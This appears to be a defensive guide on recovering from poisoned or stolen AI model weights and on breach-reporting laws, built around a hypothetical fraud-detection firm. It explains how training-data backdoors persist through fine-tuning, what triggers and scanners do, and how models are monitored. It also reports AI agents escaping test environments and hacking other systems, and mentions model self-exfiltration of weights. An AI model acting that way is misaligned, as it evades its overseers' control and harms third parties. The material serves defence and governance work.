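Each log entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate every later one. If the firm emails the newest hash to its outside lawyers every Friday, investigators can detect even a complete rewrite by checking the log against the emailed hashes. They can also use the log to list every model trained on a poisoned file, or every file used to train a faulty model.

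### Backups that production accounts can't change

An intruder with an administrator's password can delete ordinary backups along with the originals. The firm can prevent this with write-once storage, which lets no one change or delete a file before a set date. The storage should belong to a separate account with its own logins. The backup system should fetch files from production, so that no production machine holds a password for the backups. The firm should also keep one copy offline.

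Write-once storage only protects files from changes made after the firm saved them, so it will also preserve a checkpoint that was already poisoned. The firm should guard old checkpoints against theft as carefully as its other backups, and keep them off the research servers its staff use.

### Dating the change

Recovery is simple if someone edited a finished weight file. The file's hash no longer matches the recorded one, so the firm replaces the file with the signed master copy and loses no training. The edit happened between the last check that matched and the first that didn't match, so the firm should review the model's answers from that period.

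If the fault came from training data, investigators use the log to find when the model first read a poisoned file, because the model's behaviour is a poor guide to that date. In the 2025 study, models given 250 poisoned documents showed almost no sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training, though they had read more than 100 of the documents by then. A checkpoint from that period would pass a test with the trigger, but it might develop the backdoor after reading far fewer additional poisoned documents than a clean model would need.

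The firm should go back to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned record, even if later checkpoints seem to behave well. If it can't date the poisoning, it should choose a checkpoint from before the intruder could first have had access.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Suppose the hypothetical firm is training its next 70-billion-parameter model at a cost of $50,000 a day and saves a full checkpoint every week. Each checkpoint takes up about 1 TB: 140 GB for the weights, 280 GB for a more precise copy that the training program uses, and 560 GB for the optimizer state.

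The firm then finds that someone poisoned its data exactly five weeks ago. The newest clean checkpoint is at least 35 days old, and could be as much as 42 if the poisoning happened just before a weekly save. Going back to it discards $1.75 million to $2.1 million of training.

If the firm had kept only four checkpoints, all of them would be poisoned and it would have to restart training from scratch, losing $5 million if the run had already lasted 100 days. Eight checkpoints take up 8 TB. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing them costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is about the cost of 70 minutes of training.

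To work out how many checkpoints to keep, let I be the number of days between checkpoints and D the number of days it takes to discover tampering. Just after a save, the oldest of n checkpoints is (n − 1) × I days old. It has to be at least as old as the tampering, so

(n − 1) × I ≥ D, or n ≥ D/I + 1

The firm must keep checkpoints for longer than the likely delay in detecting tampering. With weekly checkpoints, a five-week delay requires at least six, and eight allow for a delay of up to seven weeks. Detection can take much longer, though. Organisations in IBM's latest survey took 183 days on average to identify a breach, and to cover that delay the firm would need 28 weekly checkpoints, at $700 a month. An automatic rule that deletes stray checkpoints after 90 days is still useful, but it shouldn't apply to this protected set.

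The firm could save storage by keeping every checkpoint for eight weeks and then one a month for a year, though going back to a monthly one could mean repeating up to three more weeks of training. Saving checkpoints daily would reduce the average loss per incident by about three days of training, or $150,000, but keeping eight weeks of them would cost an extra $14,400 a year. Daily checkpoints would roughly pay for themselves if the firm expected one such incident every ten years.

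### Choosing a remedy

Rolling back to a clean checkpoint reliably removes the backdoor because that version of the model never learned it. The firm deletes the poisoned records and resumes training from there. If the poisoned records were in the data from the start, the firm has to retrain from the beginning. If the backdoor came with a model the firm downloaded and adapted, retraining from that model won't help, and the firm needs a different starting model.

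These remedies are expensive, so firms will be tempted to repair the model they have. The simplest repair is to fine-tune it on clean examples and hope that the backdoor fades. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this on two models of about 4 billion parameters, each with six different backdoors. The triggers worked about 99% of the time before clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, they still worked 69% of the time on one model and 65% on the other, with large differences between backdoors. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers, reduced the rate to about 29% on both models.

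Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and requires the defender to know the trigger. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, then changes the weights so that they can no longer produce the difference. A basic version of the edit also weakened the model's refusals, increasing harmful answers by 14 percentage points in one test, so NEEDLE leaves the activity behind refusals largely unchanged. It lowered the triggers' success rates to 1.7% and 5%, and reduced the models' abilities by less than 1%.

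Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term, reports on experiments in which unlearning methods were given exactly the poisoned examples but often failed to remove the behaviour those examples had caused. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), the same experiments found that traces of the attack remained inside the model.

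Training a model to ignore one backdoor's trigger can also disable other backdoors. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in several models and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors, hoping to disable an attacker's too. A developer could not tell whether this had worked on a backdoor it hadn't found.

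In the same study, a short run of clean training left the backdoors intact. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor weaken slowly over a much longer run. More clean training may help, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

| Remedy | What the firm must know | How well it removes a backdoor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, then training on clean data | When the poison entered | Completely, if the checkpoint is older than the poison | Weeks of training |
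| Retraining from the beginning | Which data is poisoned | Completely, if the new data and starting model are clean | The whole training run |
| Clean fine-tuning | Nothing | Trigger still worked 65% to 69% of the time (Kim and colleagues) | Small |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | The trigger | Trigger still worked about 29% of the time (Kim and colleagues) | Small |
| Editing the weights (NEEDLE) | The trigger | Trigger still worked 1.7% to 5% of the time (Kim and colleagues) | Small; some risk to refusals |
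| Unlearning the poisoned data | Which data is poisoned | Often fails (*Position*) | Moderate |

The researchers tested small models and added the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, so the percentages may not apply to a large model poisoned early in training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) said in May that nobody knew how to remove such backdoors effectively from models in use, and argued for cleaning the data beforehand. NEEDLE is progress since then, but it only helps a firm that has found the trigger.

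An attack that rarely succeeds after an edit can still be serious. Suppose criminals have taught the hypothetical firm's model to approve any payment with a certain style of reference number. If an edit leaves each attempt with a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, criminals who try 50 payments have a 92% chance of getting at least one approved. The firm should put its previous clean model back into service while it rolls back and retrains the new one. If the model only summarised internal meetings, the firm might reasonably accept the edit and save $2 million.

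### What testing can't rule out

Ordinary tests can't show that a model is free of backdoors. If a model answers 3,000 typical prompts without a fault, the firm can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts. But this result doesn't apply to prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger, since typical prompts don't include one. Testing every possible trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million a second.

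Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can narrow the search. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment takes over the model's attention or makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the trigger easier to find.

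The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors had a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. If the firm thought there was a 30% chance of such a backdoor before the scan, a clean result would reduce that to about 5%. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the output varies, as it does when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, and that it may miss other types of backdoor.

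Other methods give investigators only a hint about the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced a list of phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was a deployment tag. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but a tester who saw them would know what to try next.

A firm with a specialised model can also search more narrowly for triggers, because it knows what an attacker would want. The hypothetical firm can run 100,000 known frauds through the model and group the results by reference style, amount, country and bank. If the model misses 2% of frauds overall but 90% of those with one reference style, it has probably been trained to miss them. This test would not find a trigger that doesn't occur in the firm's past cases.

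### Returning to service in stages

Since no test can certify the model, the firm should limit the harm an undiscovered fault could do. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service gradually, with closer monitoring and management's approval at the main steps. The hypothetical firm could do this in three stages:

1. The retrained model receives copies of real payments, but its answers have no effect. At a bank with a million payments a day, one in 1,000 of them fraudulent, a single day provides about 1,000 frauds on which to compare it with the old model.
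2. It screens 5% of payments in one region for a week, while the bank's own rules still hold large payments to new recipients.
3. It takes over that region and then the other two, a few days apart. The old model stays ready to replace it.

When a model acts as an agent, Hu and colleagues recommend checking its actions before they take effect, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command.

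The last fault went unnoticed for five weeks, so the firm should keep up the closer monitoring for longer than that. It should also keep the poisoned checkpoints, labelled and away from production, because investigators may later find a second trigger and need to test which versions respond to it.

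## Deciding whom to tell, and by when

Recovery can take weeks, but some deadlines for reporting a break-in expire within a day. One theft can oblige a firm to report to several authorities, under laws whose deadlines run from different moments. The firm's lawyers should work out which laws apply before a theft, because they won't have time afterwards.

### The main reporting laws

Three US states have reporting laws for the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) use the same threshold.

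The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the groups that wrote its safety chapter. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains the Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

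The other laws in the table aren't specific to AI. In the EU, GDPR protects personal data, NIS2 covers the cybersecurity of important services, and DORA covers financial firms. In the US, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers listed companies, and CIRCIA will cover critical infrastructure.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Does theft of weights alone count? |
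|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Office in New York's financial services department; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
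| Illinois act | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | State emergency agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under the code |
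| GDPR | Personal data breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | Only if the weights can reveal personal data |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for the most important firms | Yes, for many digital providers |
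| DORA | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and 24 after noticing it | Financial supervisor | Set by each country | Only if it affects the financial firm's critical services |
| SEC rule | Material cyber incident at a listed company | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | Public filing | Depends on the case | Yes, if material |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | Probably, if the loss is substantial |

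The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

Several of these laws are new or still changing. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed its act on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as saying that incident reports aren't required until 2028. But the bill's section on those reports has no later start date, so a developer should be ready in January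 2027.

CISA had expected to finish the CIRCIA rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The review was still pending on 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The final scope may differ from the 2024 proposal because CISA took further comments in June, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. Another coming rule would require federal contractors to report breaches of certain sensitive government data within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*.

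In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending GDPR's breach-reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. A firm should plan for 72 hours until its lawyers confirm that the change is law.

The hypothetical firm falls below every threshold in the AI-specific laws. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and adapting it adds little. The AI Act also exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The firm's duties therefore come from the general laws and its contracts.

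### When only the weights are gone

SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would usually have nothing to report under these laws until somebody was hurt. The harm could occur a year later in another country, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

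New York's original bill, posted on the State Senate's website, was broader and counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and the amendments aligned it with California's law. The theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and serious enough to report, although a narrow trigger spares officials from reports about harmless events.

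A theft that injures no one could still fall under SB 53 in unusual cases. The developer might have to report the theft if a frontier model carried it out without human supervision and caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the company's share price doesn't count. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer whose framework promises to report stolen weights could face a penalty if it doesn't report them.

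SB 53's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause only property loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't create a duty to report such thefts.

The EU's code comes closest to a direct rule on reporting stolen model weights. It treats exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the reporting deadline as five days. A provider that hasn't signed the code can more easily argue that it need not report a theft, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, infrastructure, fundamental rights or the environment, and doesn't mention theft.

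NIS2 could impose a reporting duty that many smaller firms don't expect. Under a 2024 regulation for cloud services, data centres and some other digital providers, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets, which can include model weights. A firm that serves its model over the internet from a European region may count as a cloud provider. It would then have to give a warning within 24 hours, even if no personal data has leaked.

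Under GDPR, whether stolen weights count as personal data depends on what the model has memorised. The European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models don't store personal data at all. If the hypothetical firm's memorisation test shows that its model can complete far more customer records from its training data than similar records from outside it, the firm would struggle to call the weights anonymous.

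### Judging whether the loss is material

Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an outcome is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. Stolen weights are hard to assess this way because the firm still has them and they have no market price. Companies usually record research as an expense, so the accounts may show the model as worth almost nothing, and copying it doesn't lower any figure in them.

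The firm has lost its exclusive use of the model. Training cost is a poor measure of that, because it shows what the thief saved, which may be far more or less than the owner will lose. A better method is to compare expected profits with and without the theft. Suppose the hypothetical firm's model earns $40 million a year and would stay competitive for two more years:

- There is a one in four chance that a rival uses the copy and takes 30% of the profit: 0.25 × 0.3 × $80 million = $6 million.
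- Customers who account for 10% of the profit leave because they no longer trust the firm: $8 million.
- Bringing forward the replacement model costs $4 million.
- Investigators and lawyers cost $2 million.

The total is $20 million, the same figure the firm used when it decided who could disconnect a region. If the whole company earns $25 million a year after tax, the theft is clearly material. Even if the chance that a rival uses the copy is only one in 20, the total is still $15.2 million, so the firm can decide whether the theft is material without knowing who the thief is.

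For a company that earns $5 billion a year, $20 million is 0.4% of profit. SEC staff have long warned against relying on percentages alone, and investors might care more about the company's inability to protect its main product than about the direct loss.

A listed company must make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, so it can't postpone a board meeting to delay the four-day deadline. It should prepare the calculation in advance and add the details when an incident occurs. The hypothetical firm isn't listed, but its lender may require notice of anything that could seriously harm the business.

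### Customers, suppliers and others

The bank that screens payments with the firm's model needs to hear first, because it can switch on other checks. It may also have to report under DORA within 24 hours of noticing the incident. If the firm's contract gave it three days to notify the bank, the bank might miss that deadline without knowing it had started. A four-hour limit would be more useful.

Companies that licensed data to the firm usually expect notice if someone takes it. Many licences don't make clear whether the firm should also notify them if someone takes model weights trained on the data, which might reproduce passages of it. The firm should settle this when it signs the licence.

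The firm should ask its cloud provider on the first night to preserve network records, because the provider may have some that the firm can't see and may delete them after a few weeks. Police and intelligence agencies may recognise the intruder from other cases, though telling them doesn't replace a report to a regulator. Other AI developers can look for the intruder's addresses and tools on their own systems, and one of them may already be investigating the same incident, as OpenAI was in July.

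All these notices need to be consistent. The firm can write them all from a single fact sheet that separates what it knows, what it suspects and what it doesn't know, with the time of each entry.

### What insurance pays for

A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to affected people and data recovery. It also covers income lost during an outage once a waiting period has passed, and sometimes covers a ransom. It usually excludes the lost value of the firm's own trade secrets. The firm normally has to notify the insurer promptly and get its approval before hiring anyone, so the insurer should approve the firm's chosen lawyers and investigators when it issues the policy.

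Suppose the theft comes with a 24-hour outage in all three regions, which costs $1.08 million. With a 12-hour waiting period, the policy covers half of that, plus the $2 million for investigators and lawyers. It would pay about $2.5 million of a $21 million loss, or 12%, before any deductible. The firm therefore can't rely on insurance in place of egress limits.

AI exclusions could reduce cover further. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. These exclusions mainly concern liability for what an AI system does, but broad wording about any "use" or "development" of AI might also let an insurer reject a claim over a stolen model. Lloyd's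 of London has required cyber policies since 2023 to exclude some state-backed attacks, so a company may not be covered if a government steals its model.

Before renewing its policy, the firm should ask its insurer to state in writing whether it would cover stolen model weights, poisoned training data and a customer's fraud losses after a theft.

### Telling people early or waiting

Early notice lets people protect themselves. Suppose criminals who stole a firm's fraud-detection model would cost a bank an extra $60,000 a day until the bank added other checks, which would cost $10,000 a day in delayed payments. The checks are worth adding whenever the chance of a real theft is above one in six, so the bank would want a call on the night the firm first suspected a theft.

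Early accounts are often wrong, however. Hugging Face revised its description of the July intrusion several times, and a firm that announces a theft and then withdraws the claim may lose customers needlessly. It can avoid most of these problems by saying what it has confirmed and when it will next report. For example, "We have disconnected one region and can't yet rule out theft of the model" will still accurately describe that night whatever investigators find later.

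Publicity can also warn an intruder, help a thief find buyers, or spoil a police investigation. Those are good reasons to shorten or delay an announcement, especially if the model is dangerous, but much weaker reasons not to tell the bank, since the company can do that privately. Waiting also lets an extortionist or journalist tell the story first.

Managers may fear that a report to a regulator will be used against them. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this has yet to be tested in practice. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also accepts confidential reports from members of the public, so the state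 may learn of an incident even if the developer doesn't report it.

Police can ask a firm to keep quiet, but the request doesn't automatically suspend the firm's legal deadlines. Under the SEC's rule, for example, a company may delay its filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

### Recent enforcement

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The court has not yet ruled on this allegation. Earlier warnings, including alerts that staff reviewed and dismissed, are important evidence in a claim about foreseeability.

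The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so these would be among the first cases to show how it uses them.

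Federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. Under the accord AI companies signed with President Trump in September, six of them agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

California may adopt stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a report that recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. A developer that has already practised disconnecting its regions would find a shutdown order easier to obey.

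A firm can prepare for all of these by keeping one set of records: dated drill results, a list of known weaknesses with the reason for leaving each one open, and a short note on every decision to report or not. These notes can help an opponent in court, so lawyers should advise on how to write them. Having no notes is probably worse, because the firm would have to explain its decisions from memory.

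### A notification log for the example firm

In this invented log, region 2 is in the EU, and the firm has decided in advance to treat itself as a cloud provider under NIS2. The firm counts every deadline from the first alert, which is the most cautious choice.

| Time in 2027 | What the firm knows | Whom it tells | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 February, 22:40 | Someone read the weight file without approval, and region 2 is sending data at its limit | Nobody outside | Staff disconnect the region first |
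| Friday 23:10 | Region 2 is offline and theft is possible | Banks that use region 2 | They must screen payments another way and may have DORA deadlines |
| Friday 23:40 | No innocent explanation | Chief executive and lawyers | The playbook allows one hour |
| Saturday 00:30 | The firm needs outside help | Insurer, then investigators and the cloud provider | Costs need approval; records may disappear |
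| Saturday 10:00 | The intruder could read payment requests in the server's memory | The same banks | GDPR requires a firm that handles data for others to tell them without undue delay |
| Saturday 18:00 | Theft of the weights is still unconfirmed | National cybersecurity authority | The NIS2 warning is due at 22:40 |
| Sunday 14:00 | The intruder's addresses and tools | Police and two other AI developers | Others may be under attack |
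| Monday 8 February, 09:30 | An extortion email contains part of the weights, and 9.4 GB of unexplained data left over ten days | Chief executive and board | The firm treats the theft as confirmed |
| Monday 11:00 | The likely loss is $20 million | All banks, the insurer, the lender and data licensors | Banks can delay large payments; contracts require notice |
| Monday 17:00 | The model has memorised some customers' records | Data protection and cybersecurity authorities | Both 72-hour deadlines fall at 22:40 |
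| Wednesday 10 February, 10:00 | Banks have added their checks | Other customers and the public | An announcement now helps criminals less |
| Monday 8 March | The cause and the repairs | National cybersecurity authority | The final NIS2 report is due a month after the second |

The firm tells the data protection authority what it knows on Monday and sends the rest later, which GDPR allows. It also starts working out whether the memorised records put anyone at high risk, in which case it must tell those people directly.

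If the firm were listed and its board decided on Monday that the theft was material, its SEC filing would be due on Friday 12 February. A frontier developer that had signed the EU's code would have five days from the first alert, until Wednesday evening, to report to the AI Office. It could use the template the Commission published in November 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It would probably not have to report the incident to California, New York or Illinois unless somebody had been hurt.
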